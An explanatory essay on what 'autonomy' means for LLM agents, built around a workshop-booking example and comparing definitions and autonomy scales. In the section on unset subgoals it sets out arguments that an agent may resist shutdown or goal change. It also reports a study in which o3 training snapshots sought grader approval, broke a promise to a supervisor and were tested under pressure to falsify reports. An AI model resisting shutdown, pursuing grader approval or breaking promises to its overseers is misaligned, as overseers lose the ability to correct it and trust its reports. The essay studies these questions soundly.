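# What autonomy means for AI agents that pursue goals set by people

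## Agents, goals and the people who set them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act over several steps toward a goal. Most agents today run on a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces text in response. A chatbot uses an LLM mainly to answer questions, while an agent also carries out work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, describes tools that inspect files, run commands and create or change documents to complete tasks of several steps that people hand over to them. Developers and researchers often call such systems autonomous. However, people set the agents' goals and decide which software, accounts and data the agents can use, so it is not obvious what "autonomous" can mean.

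In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that its two agent products, ChatGPT Work and Codex, had more than 35 million weekly users, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Two months later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete, on their own, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents may need more or less time than a person would.

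### How an agent works

Suppose an organiser at a company gives an agent until Friday to arrange a two-day workshop in Lisbon for 40 people, with a budget of under 20,000 euros. The organiser connects the agent to a mailbox, a calendar, a booking site and a payment card, and then turns to other work.

The language model at the centre of this agent cannot send an email or pay a deposit, because all it can do is produce text. Developers therefore put an ordinary program around the model, and that program runs a loop:

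1. The program hands the model a text that contains the organiser's instruction, a description of each available tool, and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model reads this text and writes out what to do next, often after some written reasoning.
3. If the model has named a tool and filled in the details that the tool needs, the program runs the tool. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, call such an output a tool call.
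4. The program adds the tool's result to the record, and the loop starts again.

On the first pass for the workshop, the model might search for Lisbon venues that seat 40. The booking site returns eleven rooms with prices. On the next pass, the model has those rooms in its record and checks the calendar for weeks that suit the participants. Then it writes to a hotel. The hotel replies that the room is free on only one Tuesday and Wednesday in the spring, and the agent can now move the dates or try elsewhere, though nobody wrote a rule for this situation. The model stays the same between passes, but the record grows, and a different reply from the hotel could have led to a different next step.

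*Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes agents in much the same way, as typically just "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". At each step, the agent needs feedback from outside the model, such as the booking site's confirmation, to judge its progress. Without it, the model could write that it had reserved the room when no reservation existed.

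The loop usually ends when the model writes a final report without calling another tool. Developers also commonly add stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of passes, and can have the agent pause at certain points to ask a person. A person intervenes when they approve, correct, redirect or stop one of the agent's decisions.

A programmer could have built the same service without letting the model choose the steps. The program might always ask the same three hotels for a quote, compare the prices and book the cheapest. Anthropic calls such a system a workflow. A language model may still write the emails, but the programmer sets the sequence of steps in advance. In an agent, the model directs the process. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems, where developers cannot predict how many steps a solution will take, but warns that agents cost more and that their errors can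 compound. If the workshop agent misreads a date early on, the wrong date may end up in every later email.

Not everyone uses the word "agent" in this way. Lassiter and Bent found that it still has no standard definition, and that people apply it both to systems that merely call a tool and to systems that pursue an objective over many steps. They quote OpenAI's current definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". OpenAI thus emphasizes that the user can stay out of the work, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model controls how the work proceeds. The software writer Simon Willison, who compares OpenAI's products with the idea of "tools in a loop", considers OpenAI the biggest single source of confusion. In 2025 the company used the name "agent" for both a feature that operates a web browser and a kit for developers, and only the kit comes close to that idea.

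The confusion affects how people use agents. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Others hesitated to give an instruction because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response.

### Whom an agent acts for, and with what

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The term comes from law and economics. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the examples of a client, for whom an attorney acts, and shareholders, for whom company directors act. In the Lisbon case, the principal is the organiser or the company the organiser works for.

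A goal is a state of affairs that the agent is meant to bring about or maintain. The workshop is a goal to bring about, and the agent has finished once the bookings are in place. Keeping a shared calendar free of clashes would be a goal to maintain, which has no natural end. Companies now sell agents for this second kind of work too. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) presents agents that can take on "ongoing responsibilities". The word "goal" does not imply in either case that the agent wishes for anything. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise describe AI agents without assuming that they have human-like mental states.

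An agent usually reaches a goal by way of subgoals, which are intermediate goals it adopts because they help it reach a further one. The idea is old in AI. The computer scientist Ian Witten (1985), in *In Search of "Autonomy"*, illustrates it with programs that interpreted simple stories. If John takes a cab to a restaurant, such a program treats the cab ride as a way of getting near the restaurant, and getting near the restaurant as a step toward dinner or a pleasant evening. The workshop agent might adopt the subgoals of getting three quotes and finding out how many guests are vegetarian, even though the organiser mentioned neither.

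The environment is everything the agent can perceive and affect, including its tools, permissions and data. For the workshop agent, it is mostly messages, web pages and account balances. A leak in the hotel's ceiling does not affect the agent's choices until someone reports it in a form the agent can read.

A tool is software that the agent calls to perform an operation, and it has no goal of its own. Some tools, such as a venue search, bring in information, and others, such as a payment tool, send something out. A needless search wastes a few seconds, but the organiser may find it hard to recover a mistaken payment.

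People who build an agent's tools influence what it does even when they leave its goal alone. Anthropic reports that a coding agent it built made mistakes with file paths written relative to the current folder after the agent had moved to a different one. The developers changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the model then used it without error. They also report spending more time improving the tools than the overall instructions. This is one company's account of one project, but it illustrates why a description of an agent has to cover its environment as well as its model and its goal.

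An agent can also pass part of its task to another agent, called a subagent. An agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to subagents is called an orchestrator. For example, the workshop agent might start a subagent to find a caterer for 40 people. The subagent runs its own loop, with its own searches, emails and choices, and sends back a recommendation. A currency converter, by contrast, performs only the operation the agent requests. The workshop agent does not become a principal by delegating, because the subagent is still acting for the organiser.

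Anthropic suggests dividing the work this way when nobody can predict the parts of a task, since the orchestrating model then determines them for each case. Its guide lists the arrangement among workflows, although the model makes a decision that a programmer makes in simpler workflows. The border between workflows and agents is therefore less sharp in practice than in the two definitions.

With these terms it is possible to set out what people have decided about the workshop and what they have not:

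| What people have fixed | What they have left open |
|---|---|
| The event: two days in Lisbon for 40 people | The dates, the venue and the caterer |
| The budget: under 20,000 euros | How to divide the money between the room, the food and other costs |
| The deadline: all arrangements made by Friday | The order of the steps, and when to stop looking for a better offer |
| The accounts: mailbox, calendar, booking site and payment card | Whom to write to, and what to hand to other agents |

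The organiser left the items on the right open on purpose, because settling them is most of the work of arranging a workshop and the organiser wanted someone or something else to do it.

### Where the word "autonomy" comes from

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek *autos*, "self", and *nomos*, "law". The Greeks used the word for cities that lived under their own laws rather than a foreign power's. The later senses that Witten copies from the Oxford dictionary are close to this original meaning. They include a state's right to govern itself, a person's liberty to follow their own will, and Immanuel Kant's doctrine of a will that sets its own law. A separate entry for biology adds "organic independence".

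By the Greek standard, the workshop agent does not seem very autonomous. The organiser alone chose the workshop, the city, the number of guests and the budget. Still, the agent may choose a hotel and commit several thousand euros while the organiser is in a meeting, and it is reasonable to want a word for acting without supervision in this way.

Computer scientists disagreed on this point well before language models. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven influential definitions of an agent, two of which differ on whose goals an agent pursues. Franklin and Graesser wrote in 1997 that an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda". Two years later, Wooldridge described agents as capable of autonomous action "in order to meet their design objectives", which somebody else has given them. The workshop agent easily fits Wooldridge's description, but it fits Franklin and Graesser's only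 if an agenda that comes from an organiser can count as the agent's own.

In 1985, Witten separated two meanings of autonomy. One is self-government, which for a computer system Witten took to mean seeking goals, setting its own goals and choosing how to pursue them. Witten found that the AI programs of the time were still open to the old criticism that their goals were "merely planted there by the programmer". Witten added that people and animals may not be so different, because biologists had traced needs such as hunger and thirst to brain mechanisms that no animal chooses. Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about what would make a goal a system's own.

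The other strand is independence. Witten took it from biology, where it means an organism's ability to hold itself together while its surroundings change, and also found it in software. In 1982 Shoch and Hupp described "worm" programs that spread over the idle computers of a network. If one part of a worm stopped responding, the other parts looked for a free machine and started a replacement. Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running one night and found dozens of crashed machines the next morning. When they restarted a machine, the worm soon took it over again. Programmers supplied the worm's purpose separately, and it could be as modest as showing a picture on every screen or running an alarm clock. A system can therefore be highly independent without any self-government in choosing its goals.

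Witten's organisms and worms are autonomous in that they are independent of changing surroundings and failing parts, but for present-day agents "autonomy" mostly means independence from people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel understand an AI agent's autonomy as the capacity to act "without external direction or control", and observe that this direction or control usually comes from the principal. This use also has early precedents. Witten recalls Warren McCulloch's 1954 remark, later quoted with approval by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that free will presumably means only that we can distinguish what we intend from "some intervention in our action". Witten notes drily that a robot mouse would then have free will if it met a new obstacle in a maze it had already mapped.

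The two strands involve different facts about the workshop agent. Judging its self-government means looking at where the goal of holding a workshop came from and how much the agent decided for itself while pursuing it. Its independence depends partly on whether the organiser has to approve the hotel before the agent pays the deposit. The organiser can change that requirement midweek while the model and the goal stay the same.

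## Choosing goals and choosing means

The workshop agent did not decide that there should be a workshop. For anyone who takes "autonomy" in its Greek sense, this seems to settle the matter, and the reasoning needs only three premises:

1. Autonomy is self-rule.
2. A system rules itself only if it has goals of its own.
3. The agent's goals came from someone else.

If these are true, and if a goal that came from someone else cannot be the agent's own, then no agent that works toward a goal set by a person is autonomous, including the workshop agent. The condition about where a goal came from is easy to overlook because it sounds obvious, but it is much less obvious when applied to people. A nurse who joins a hospital takes on goals the hospital already had, and few people would conclude that the nurse is no longer self-governing.

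### Where a goal comes from

In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) formally define a goal as a pair, G = {s, F}, where s is the system's current state and F is a set of final states. The system achieves the goal by reaching any state in F, and s must lie outside F, or the goal would already be achieved. The definition does not specify who chooses F. For the workshop agent, the current state contains no bookings, and F contains every combination of venue, dates and caterer that fits the organiser's instruction. The instruction fixes this set but leaves open which combination the agent will book.

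Covrigaru and Lindsay acknowledge that the definition does not fit goals to maintain something, such as a maid's duty to always keep clean dishes in the cabinets. They call such goals homeostatic, a term from biology for keeping a condition stable.

They also sort goals by origin. A built-in goal exists when the system starts, while an acquired goal appears later. An endogenous goal forms inside the system, for example through learning or problem solving, while an exogenous goal comes from outside, already formulated as a goal. The workshop goal is acquired and exogenous.

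Covrigaru and Lindsay conclude that a system's autonomy doesn't depend on whether it acquires new goals or on whether its goals originate inside it. The operating system Unix acquires a goal whenever a user starts a program, and a program that produced goals at random would have endogenous goals, but most people would call neither autonomous. Covrigaru and Lindsay also doubt that any system can have truly new goals. In a deterministic system, a goal either comes from the environment or forms as a subgoal of an existing one. They assume that animals and people are deterministic systems too, so if autonomy required goals with no outside origin, dogs and humans would not be autonomous, and neither would computers.

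For Covrigaru and Lindsay, autonomy depends on choosing among several top-level goals, meaning goals that are not subgoals of anything else. Someone who decides between watching television and going to the cinema makes an autonomous decision even if they already had both goals. A chess program cannot make such a decision because it can only play chess. Choosing among subgoals does not count, since every subgoal depends on the goal above it, and problem-solving programs of the time already generated subgoals automatically. Covrigaru and Lindsay also expect an autonomous system to have some homeostatic goals and to cope with a changing environment. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree, and as partly "in the eye of the beholder".

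This account leaves unclear what settles the choice between television and cinema. If a programmer had written a fixed order of priority, the selection would hardly look like self-rule. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, fill this gap with motivations, their term for standing sources of goals. Greed, their example, is not a goal, because it does not specify a state of affairs to bring about, but it may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. In their model, a motivation has a kind, a strength, and a marker for whether the strength is fixed or variable. Hunger, for instance, grows while an agent goes without food. The agent looks through a store of known goals and selects those that would best serve its current motivations.

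Luck and colleagues say this ability to generate goals defines autonomy. They call this the strong view, on which a system either has the ability or lacks it. On the weak view, autonomy means independence from others and comes in degrees. They accept the weak view as a useful approximation for practical work, but point out that an agent can depend on others for a particular goal without losing its autonomy.

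The strong view supports the premise that self-rule requires goals of one's own, but on this view the requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. An agent can generate a goal by retrieving one from a store, and a designer may have installed its motivations. Luck and colleagues recommend that designers choose motivations that keep an agent's behavior within bounds. A robot could therefore generate its own goals, in their sense, even if people had supplied everything those goals came from.

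### Taking on someone else's goal

In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi treats autonomy as a relation in which a system is autonomous from someone, with respect to a particular goal, in a particular context. The workshop agent may be autonomous from the organiser in choosing a hotel but not in setting the budget.

Castelfranchi also distinguishes executive autonomy, the freedom to decide how to reach a goal that someone else has set, from goal autonomy, the ability to generate or choose one's own top-level goals. Castelfranchi considers only goal autonomy to be complete autonomy.

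An agent with its own goals can still work toward other people's. Castelfranchi uses the term "goal adoption" for cases where one agent comes to have a goal because it believes that another agent has it. The motive can be altruism, a common aim or exchange, as with Adam Smith's butcher and baker, who provide dinner out of regard for their own interest. A Lisbon caterer who feeds the 40 guests for a fee has adopted the organiser's goal, and could have turned the job down. Castelfranchi distinguishes adopted goals, including orders that one could disobey, from goals that someone has written into a system without giving it a real choice. Luck and colleagues draw a similar line between autonomous agents, which help others only when their own motivations favor it, and "server" agents, which just receive goals.

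It is not entirely clear which side of this line the workshop agent falls on. Language models do decline some requests, so the agent might have refused a harmful task. But developers trained the models to decline, and the agent has no obvious motive of its own for arranging a workshop, whereas the caterer works for a fee. An ordinary run gives good evidence of executive autonomy but little of goal autonomy.

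All of these accounts define autonomy by how a system handles its goals. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, instead defines it by who holds authority over the system. The definition relies on the idea of a mandate, a revocable authorisation that specifies what an agent may do for its principal. An agent is delegated if an operative mandate exists and autonomous if nobody holds one. The origin of the goal doesn't matter. If a person gave an agent a goal and then surrendered all authority over how the agent pursues it, Ferreira would classify that agent as autonomous.

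Ownership does not settle the matter either. A vendor may be able to switch an agent off while a customer holds the mandate and decides what the agent may do. Ferreira also classifies a self-driving car as delegated, however well it drives on its own, because its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

This criterion is attractive because people can check it without working out what goes on inside a model. They need to find out who can withdraw or change the authorisation. In the Lisbon case the organiser can, so the agent is delegated. If the organiser left the company and nobody else had authority over the task, the agent would become autonomous, even though its model and goal had not changed. Its owner would then be responsible for it.

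One drawback of the criterion is that it doesn't measure how much an agent does without people. An agent that needs approval for every email and an agent that works unsupervised for a month are equally delegated as long as someone can revoke their mandates. Ferreira treats self-sufficiency as a separate property, so it needs a different measure.

### Four systems compared

The differences are easier to see when each account is applied to the same three systems: a chess program that calculates moves, a self-play game agent that learns a game by playing against copies of itself, and the workshop agent.

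The last is an always-on assistant that decides when to act. In one of Ferreira's examples, the assistant overhears a colleague asking its principal for a revised report by Friday, and the principal agrees. Without being instructed to, the assistant checks the calendar, sees that Friday is already full, reserves time earlier in the week and drafts an outline. It doesn't send anything, because its rules forbid unconfirmed messages, and it waits for a break in the conversation before mentioning what it has done.

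| System | Covrigaru and Lindsay | Luck and colleagues, strong view | Castelfranchi | Ferreira |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Not autonomous: only one top-level goal | Not autonomous: no motivations | Executive autonomy at most | Probably not an agent |
| Self-play game agent | Not autonomous: only one top-level goal | Not autonomous: no motivations | Executive autonomy | Autonomous: nobody holds a mandate |
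| Workshop agent | Not autonomous: only one top-level goal | Not autonomous: no motivations | Executive autonomy | Delegated: the organiser can revoke the mandate |
| Always-on assistant | Largely autonomous: several standing goals to choose among | Autonomous if its standing duties work as motivations | Executive autonomy over a wider range of decisions | Delegated: the principal can revoke the mandate |

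Covrigaru and Lindsay judge the chess program themselves, and Ferreira classifies the self-play agent and the assistant. The other entries apply each account's definitions to cases it does not discuss, and some are open to dispute. For example, Castelfranchi groups motives from evolution with those from a designer, as goals that are inborn or given. If evolved motives can be a person's own, it is hard to see why designed ones could never be a machine's own.

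The criteria conflict most clearly over the self-play agent and the assistant. The assistant is more autonomous by Covrigaru and Lindsay's criteria, because it has several continuing responsibilities and decides which of them needs attention. Ferreira's criterion reverses the order, because the assistant answers to a principal and the self-play agent does not. But if a researcher sets the self-play agent's goal and keeps the authority to override the agent, Ferreira's own definition would make the researcher a principal and the agent delegated.

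None of the accounts attributes goal autonomy to the workshop agent. Depending on the account, this is because the agent has nothing else to choose, has no motivations from which to generate goals, or has a principal who can revoke its mandate. Each of these facts could change while the goal still came from a person, so none of the accounts reaches its result merely because the organiser supplied the goal. The three-premise argument is therefore right that the agent lacks goal autonomy, but its reason is incomplete. The argument also has no bearing on how much executive autonomy the agent has.

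Moral and political philosophers usually mean something more when they call a person autonomous. Kant held that people have a dignity everyone else must respect because they can give themselves a moral law. Philosophers who write about personal autonomy are concerned with whether people direct their lives by values they accept as their own, and they usually treat this as a reason not to interfere with them. For example, a doctor who is certain an operation would help still needs the patient's consent.

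None of the four accounts implies a comparable claim to respect. Luck and colleagues suggest that future researchers might control autonomous agents through "some analogue" of drugging or hypnosis, which would be alarming if autonomy in their sense gave an agent a right to be left alone. Ferreira wants every agent, even an autonomous one, to have an identifiable owner with the power to shut it down. Whether any AI system deserves moral consideration is a separate question, and counting its top-level goals or identifying its principal would not answer it.

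### Subgoals that nobody set

Even when a person sets the top-level goal, the agent forms many of the subgoals, as when the workshop agent decides to get three quotes. These subgoals depend on the organiser's goal, since the agent would have no reason to pursue them if the organiser cancelled the event. But the organiser did not choose them and may never learn of them.

Most subgoals are specific to the task, but some would help with almost any task. Researchers have worried about these in particular because they could bring an agent into conflict with the people it works for. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

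Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the argument to the example of a chess robot. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play once it is turned off, so it has a reason to keep people from turning it off. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) contains a similar argument about resources. Most goals require physical and computational resources, and having more resources usually makes a better outcome possible, so a system seeking the best outcome will tend to adopt subgoals of acquiring them.

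The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known formulation. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls it the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For self-preservation, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. An agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
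2. If the agent is still running at that later time, it can often do something that makes success more likely.
3. The agent therefore has a reason to keep running, even if it places no value on its own survival.

Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal later, which gives it a reason to prevent anyone from changing it. The argument does not apply to subgoals, which a competent agent will revise whenever it learns something useful. Bostrom also finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Many people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to file them.

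If the thesis is correct, an agent given a harmless goal could resist being switched off, even though no one intended it to. One objection is that the argument overlooks the difference between what is useful to have and what is rational to pursue. Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help with many of a person's projects, yet most people sensibly don't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. An agent likewise has to weigh the time, effort and risk of acquiring resources against its other options. If its only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stockpiling resources would delay the delivery.

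Gallow also tests the thesis mathematically, by considering an agent that always chooses rationally and whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. If the agent has n options, an option is convergent in a weak sense when the agent's chance of choosing it is greater than 1 in n. Gallow finds that the agent is biased toward choices that leave less to chance, toward those that preserve its current desires, and toward those that give it more options later, but finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. Bostrom's argument about preserving goals therefore holds up better than the argument about staying switched on.

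Neither conclusion transfers directly to today's agents. People do not choose goals for agents at random. Gallow assumes that they do only for the sake of argument, and notes that a system trained for a task may well be more likely to want to perform that task than to want something arbitrary. The details of the goal therefore matter a great deal. The workshop agent resembles the milk delivery, since it has a deadline, a small budget and a point at which the work is finished. An agent that has to keep a calendar free of clashes indefinitely fits Bostrom's first step more closely, because it could always still be useful at some later time.

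### The goal intended, the goal stated and the goal pursued

So far, "the agent's goal" has meant the goal the organiser gave it, but the phrase can refer to three different things. The intended goal is what the organiser actually wants, perhaps a workshop that helps 40 colleagues work together. The stated goal is what the organiser wrote down, including the city, budget and deadline. The pursued goal is the one that best explains what the trained system does, including in situations where different goals would lead to different behavior.

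The stated goal can differ from the intended goal because instructions are incomplete, and the goal a model pursues can differ from the stated goal because of how developers train it. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a grader (usually an automated process) scores what the model does, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If two goals lead to the same scores during training, the scores cannot determine which one the model will pursue afterwards.

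In a well-known example, developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce the concern that language models may learn to pursue whatever the grader rewards, which it calls reward-seeking. In one of the paper's tests, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 after a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers.

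Reward-seeking is difficult to measure, because a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like a model that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes a way to separate them:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world and have a language model turn the description into thousands of documents, such as articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards one behavior while the users or the developer prefer the opposite.
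2. They train one copy of a model on these documents, so that it takes on the corresponding beliefs.
3. They train another copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. They give both copies the same task and compare how often each behavior occurs.

The documents have to describe a conflict between what the grader rewards and what someone else wants. If a model learned only that graders reward a certain style of code, it might conclude that users like this style too and adopt it for their sake.

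Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research applied the method to four snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3 model. They began with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots followed the grader's preferences more strongly than earlier ones. When the documents described a conflict between users and the company's leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little between snapshots.

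They then turned to honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish a coding task. The fictional documents set a grader that rewards finishing the task against company leaders who demand honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often each snapshot broke its promise:

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
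|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot had broken the promise about as often before the researchers trained it on any documents, so the belief that graders reward finished tasks did not create the behavior. The 9 percent figure is more revealing, because the late snapshot mostly kept its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, and mostly broke it when only the company's leaders wanted honesty. A similar pattern appeared in a second test that pressured the model to falsify reports.

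To check the method, the researchers also applied it to models they had trained to please the user, the grader or the company's leadership. It identified the right party in most cases, although the model trained to please users sometimes appeared to favor the grader.

These results show that the pursued goal can differ from the stated one, but not how often this happens in products. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run without safety training, and mostly from short coding tasks. Training on fictional documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. The researchers' definition covers both a model that treats the grader's approval as an end in itself and one that seeks it as a means to something else, so the experiment does not identify a final goal.

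Still, the findings complicate the premise that an agent's goals came from someone else, because training can leave an agent with a goal that no person set and that the agent did not choose. Developers build the grader but do not intend its approval to be the goal, and an organiser who asks for a workshop has probably never heard of the grader. A model that seeks this approval does not show goal autonomy by doing so, because it did not choose that goal from among several.

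## Independence from human intervention and the scales that grade it

The organiser's mailbox and the agent's record would show whether anyone approved the hotel, but finding out which goal a trained model pursues takes an elaborate experiment. Independence is therefore a better starting point than self-government for a definition of autonomy that can be applied to real agents.

If autonomy is a relation, as Castelfranchi holds, such a definition must specify four things: the agent, whoever it is autonomous from, the goal and the context. In the Lisbon case, the context might be a week in which the card has money on it and the organiser is busy. Changing any of the four can change whether the agent counts as autonomous. For example, it may be autonomous from the organiser but not from the company that supplies its language model, which could end the service that week. Other people can't check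 a claim that the agent is autonomous unless the claim specifies all four.

### Intervening in a decision

Barber and Martin, in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, turn this relation into a matter of degree. They begin with the common idea that autonomy is freedom from human intervention, oversight or control. They then widen it to cover intervention by any other agent, because in a system of many agents a person may be far removed from what a particular one does. However, no agent is free from every outside effect, so they distinguish three kinds of intervention:

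- Others change the agent's environment, as when another company books the room that the workshop agent wanted.
- Others influence the agent's beliefs, as when a caterer tells it that a menu contains no nuts.
- Others take part in deciding which subgoals the agent pursues, as when the organiser tells it to get quotes only from hotels near the airport.

Only the airport instruction reduces the agent's autonomy in their main sense. They define an agent's degree of autonomy with respect to a goal as the degree to which the process of deciding how to pursue that goal is "free from intervention by any other agent". This measures executive autonomy, since the goal itself may come from anyone.

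Barber and Martin apply the definition to one goal at a time. People who disagree about whether a thermostat is autonomous should easily agree that it keeps a room within a temperature range by itself and that it does not choose the temperature. Their remaining disagreement is about which of these goals matters more.

The line between information and instruction is harder to draw. Suppose the organiser tells the agent that colleagues complained about noise at one of the hotels last year. Barber and Martin would classify the message by its main effect, but they acknowledge that tracing a change in an agent to a particular message is difficult, especially for someone who doesn't know how the agent works. A language model may well treat the remark as an order to book elsewhere.

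Huber (1999), in *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures*, counts influence on beliefs as well. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, the parts of a common agent design.) Huber gives an agent separate scores for its beliefs, goals, intentions and capabilities. Each score is the number of layers of reasoning and representation an outside influence must pass through. A score of zero means outsiders can exert influence directly, and an infinite score means nothing outside can affect the agent, which Huber considers a probable sign of a "completely sociopathic" one. A workshop agent with some protection of this kind would be less likely to pay a fraudulent invoice, but with an infinite score it could never take in the hotel's reply. Huber's count also requires a program with separate stores of beliefs, goals and plans, which a language model does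 not have.

In their slides, Barber, Martin and Graser (2002) place an agent's share in the decisions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the agent is command-driven, so it makes no decisions and obeys a master. True consensus, in which agents share the decisions as members of a team, lies between the ends. At 1 the agent plans alone, whether or not it gives orders to others. Each arrangement specifies which agents decide, which goals they decide about, and which agents have to carry out the result. For instance, the organiser and the workshop agent might choose the hotel together, while only the agent books it. The agents can also change the arrangement as they work, for example when one runs short of time.

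The line from 0 to 1 has no rule for counting decisions. If the agent makes two hundred small decisions and the organiser picks the hotel, the agent has made nearly all the decisions but perhaps not the most important one. Most later scales describe a few recognisable arrangements instead of using fractions.

### What the scales grade

To compare the scales, suppose the organiser lets the agent do everything alone except pay a deposit, for which it has to ask first.

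The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. It has ten levels, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated in a shorter form. In paraphrase:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
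2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

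The scale grades each decision separately, by who chooses, who has final say and who is told. Paying the deposit is at level 5. Writing to hotels is at level 7 if the agent reports every email, and at level 8 if it reports them only when the organiser asks. The same agent therefore operates at different levels for different decisions.

Carmakers use a scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise. It grades how much of the driving the car does, under what conditions, and whether a person has to stand by. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car has a single assisting function, and at level 2 it combines several, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4 it needs no driver under specific conditions, and at level 5 it never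 needs one.

The workshop agent is closest to level 3 on the driving scale, since the organiser has to be available when it asks about the deposit. The comparison is loose because a driver may have to take over within seconds, while the organiser can answer hours later. The driving scale also has no level for a person who approves one manoeuvre and ignores the rest.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role and illustrate each level with the same agent, which has the same model and tools and is always asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

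- As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, while the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report on demand.
- As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over its part at any time.
- As a consultant, the user gives feedback and preferences, but the agent plans and does the work.
- As an approver, the user signs off consequential actions and helps when the agent gets stuck, for example by supplying a password.
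- As an observer, the user can read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other means of control.

The organiser who signs off the deposit is an approver, which puts the workshop agent at level 4 of 5.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the driving scale to AI agents. At A.0, the system can act only as its principal dictates. At A.1 it can do a single automated task and at A.2 a range of them, with the principal ready to take control at any time. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.4 it can do everything alone in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in the rest. At A.5 it can perform all tasks "without oversight or control". The deposit is a critical decision, so the workshop agent is at A.3.

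Now suppose that on Wednesday the organiser drops the rule and lets the agent pay without asking.

| Scale | What it grades | Agent must ask before paying | Agent may pay without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barber and colleagues | Share in deciding how to pursue a goal, from 0 to 1 | Below 1 for booking the hotel | 1, or close to it |
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who chooses, who has the last word and who is told, for one decision | Level 5 of 10 for the deposit | Level 7 or 8, depending on what the agent reports |
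| Driving levels, by analogy | How much of the task the machine does, and whether a person must stand by | Level 3, on a scale from 0 to 5 | Level 4 |
| Feng and colleagues | The role that the design gives the user | Level 4 of 5 | Still level 4, if the agent asks for help when stuck |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How many tasks the system can do without its principal | A.3, on a scale from A.0 to A.5 | A.4 |

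Now that the organiser has given up the final say over several thousand euros, the agent moves up on four of the scales but not on Feng and colleagues' scale. It would reach their level 5 only if it kept working without any help and the organiser could no longer send it instructions. The scales' highest levels also differ. Feng and colleagues leave the observer an off-switch, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.5 involves no control at all, and Sheridan and Verplank's level 10 covers a computer that ignores a person who may be present. "Fully autonomous" can therefore refer to at least three different arrangements.

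### Capability, automation and self-sufficiency

These scales are all meant to describe how an agent and a person divide the work, but readers can easily mistake them for measures of how good the agent is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's wording makes this mistake easier because it refers to what a system "can" do, which might mean what it is able to do or what it is allowed to do.

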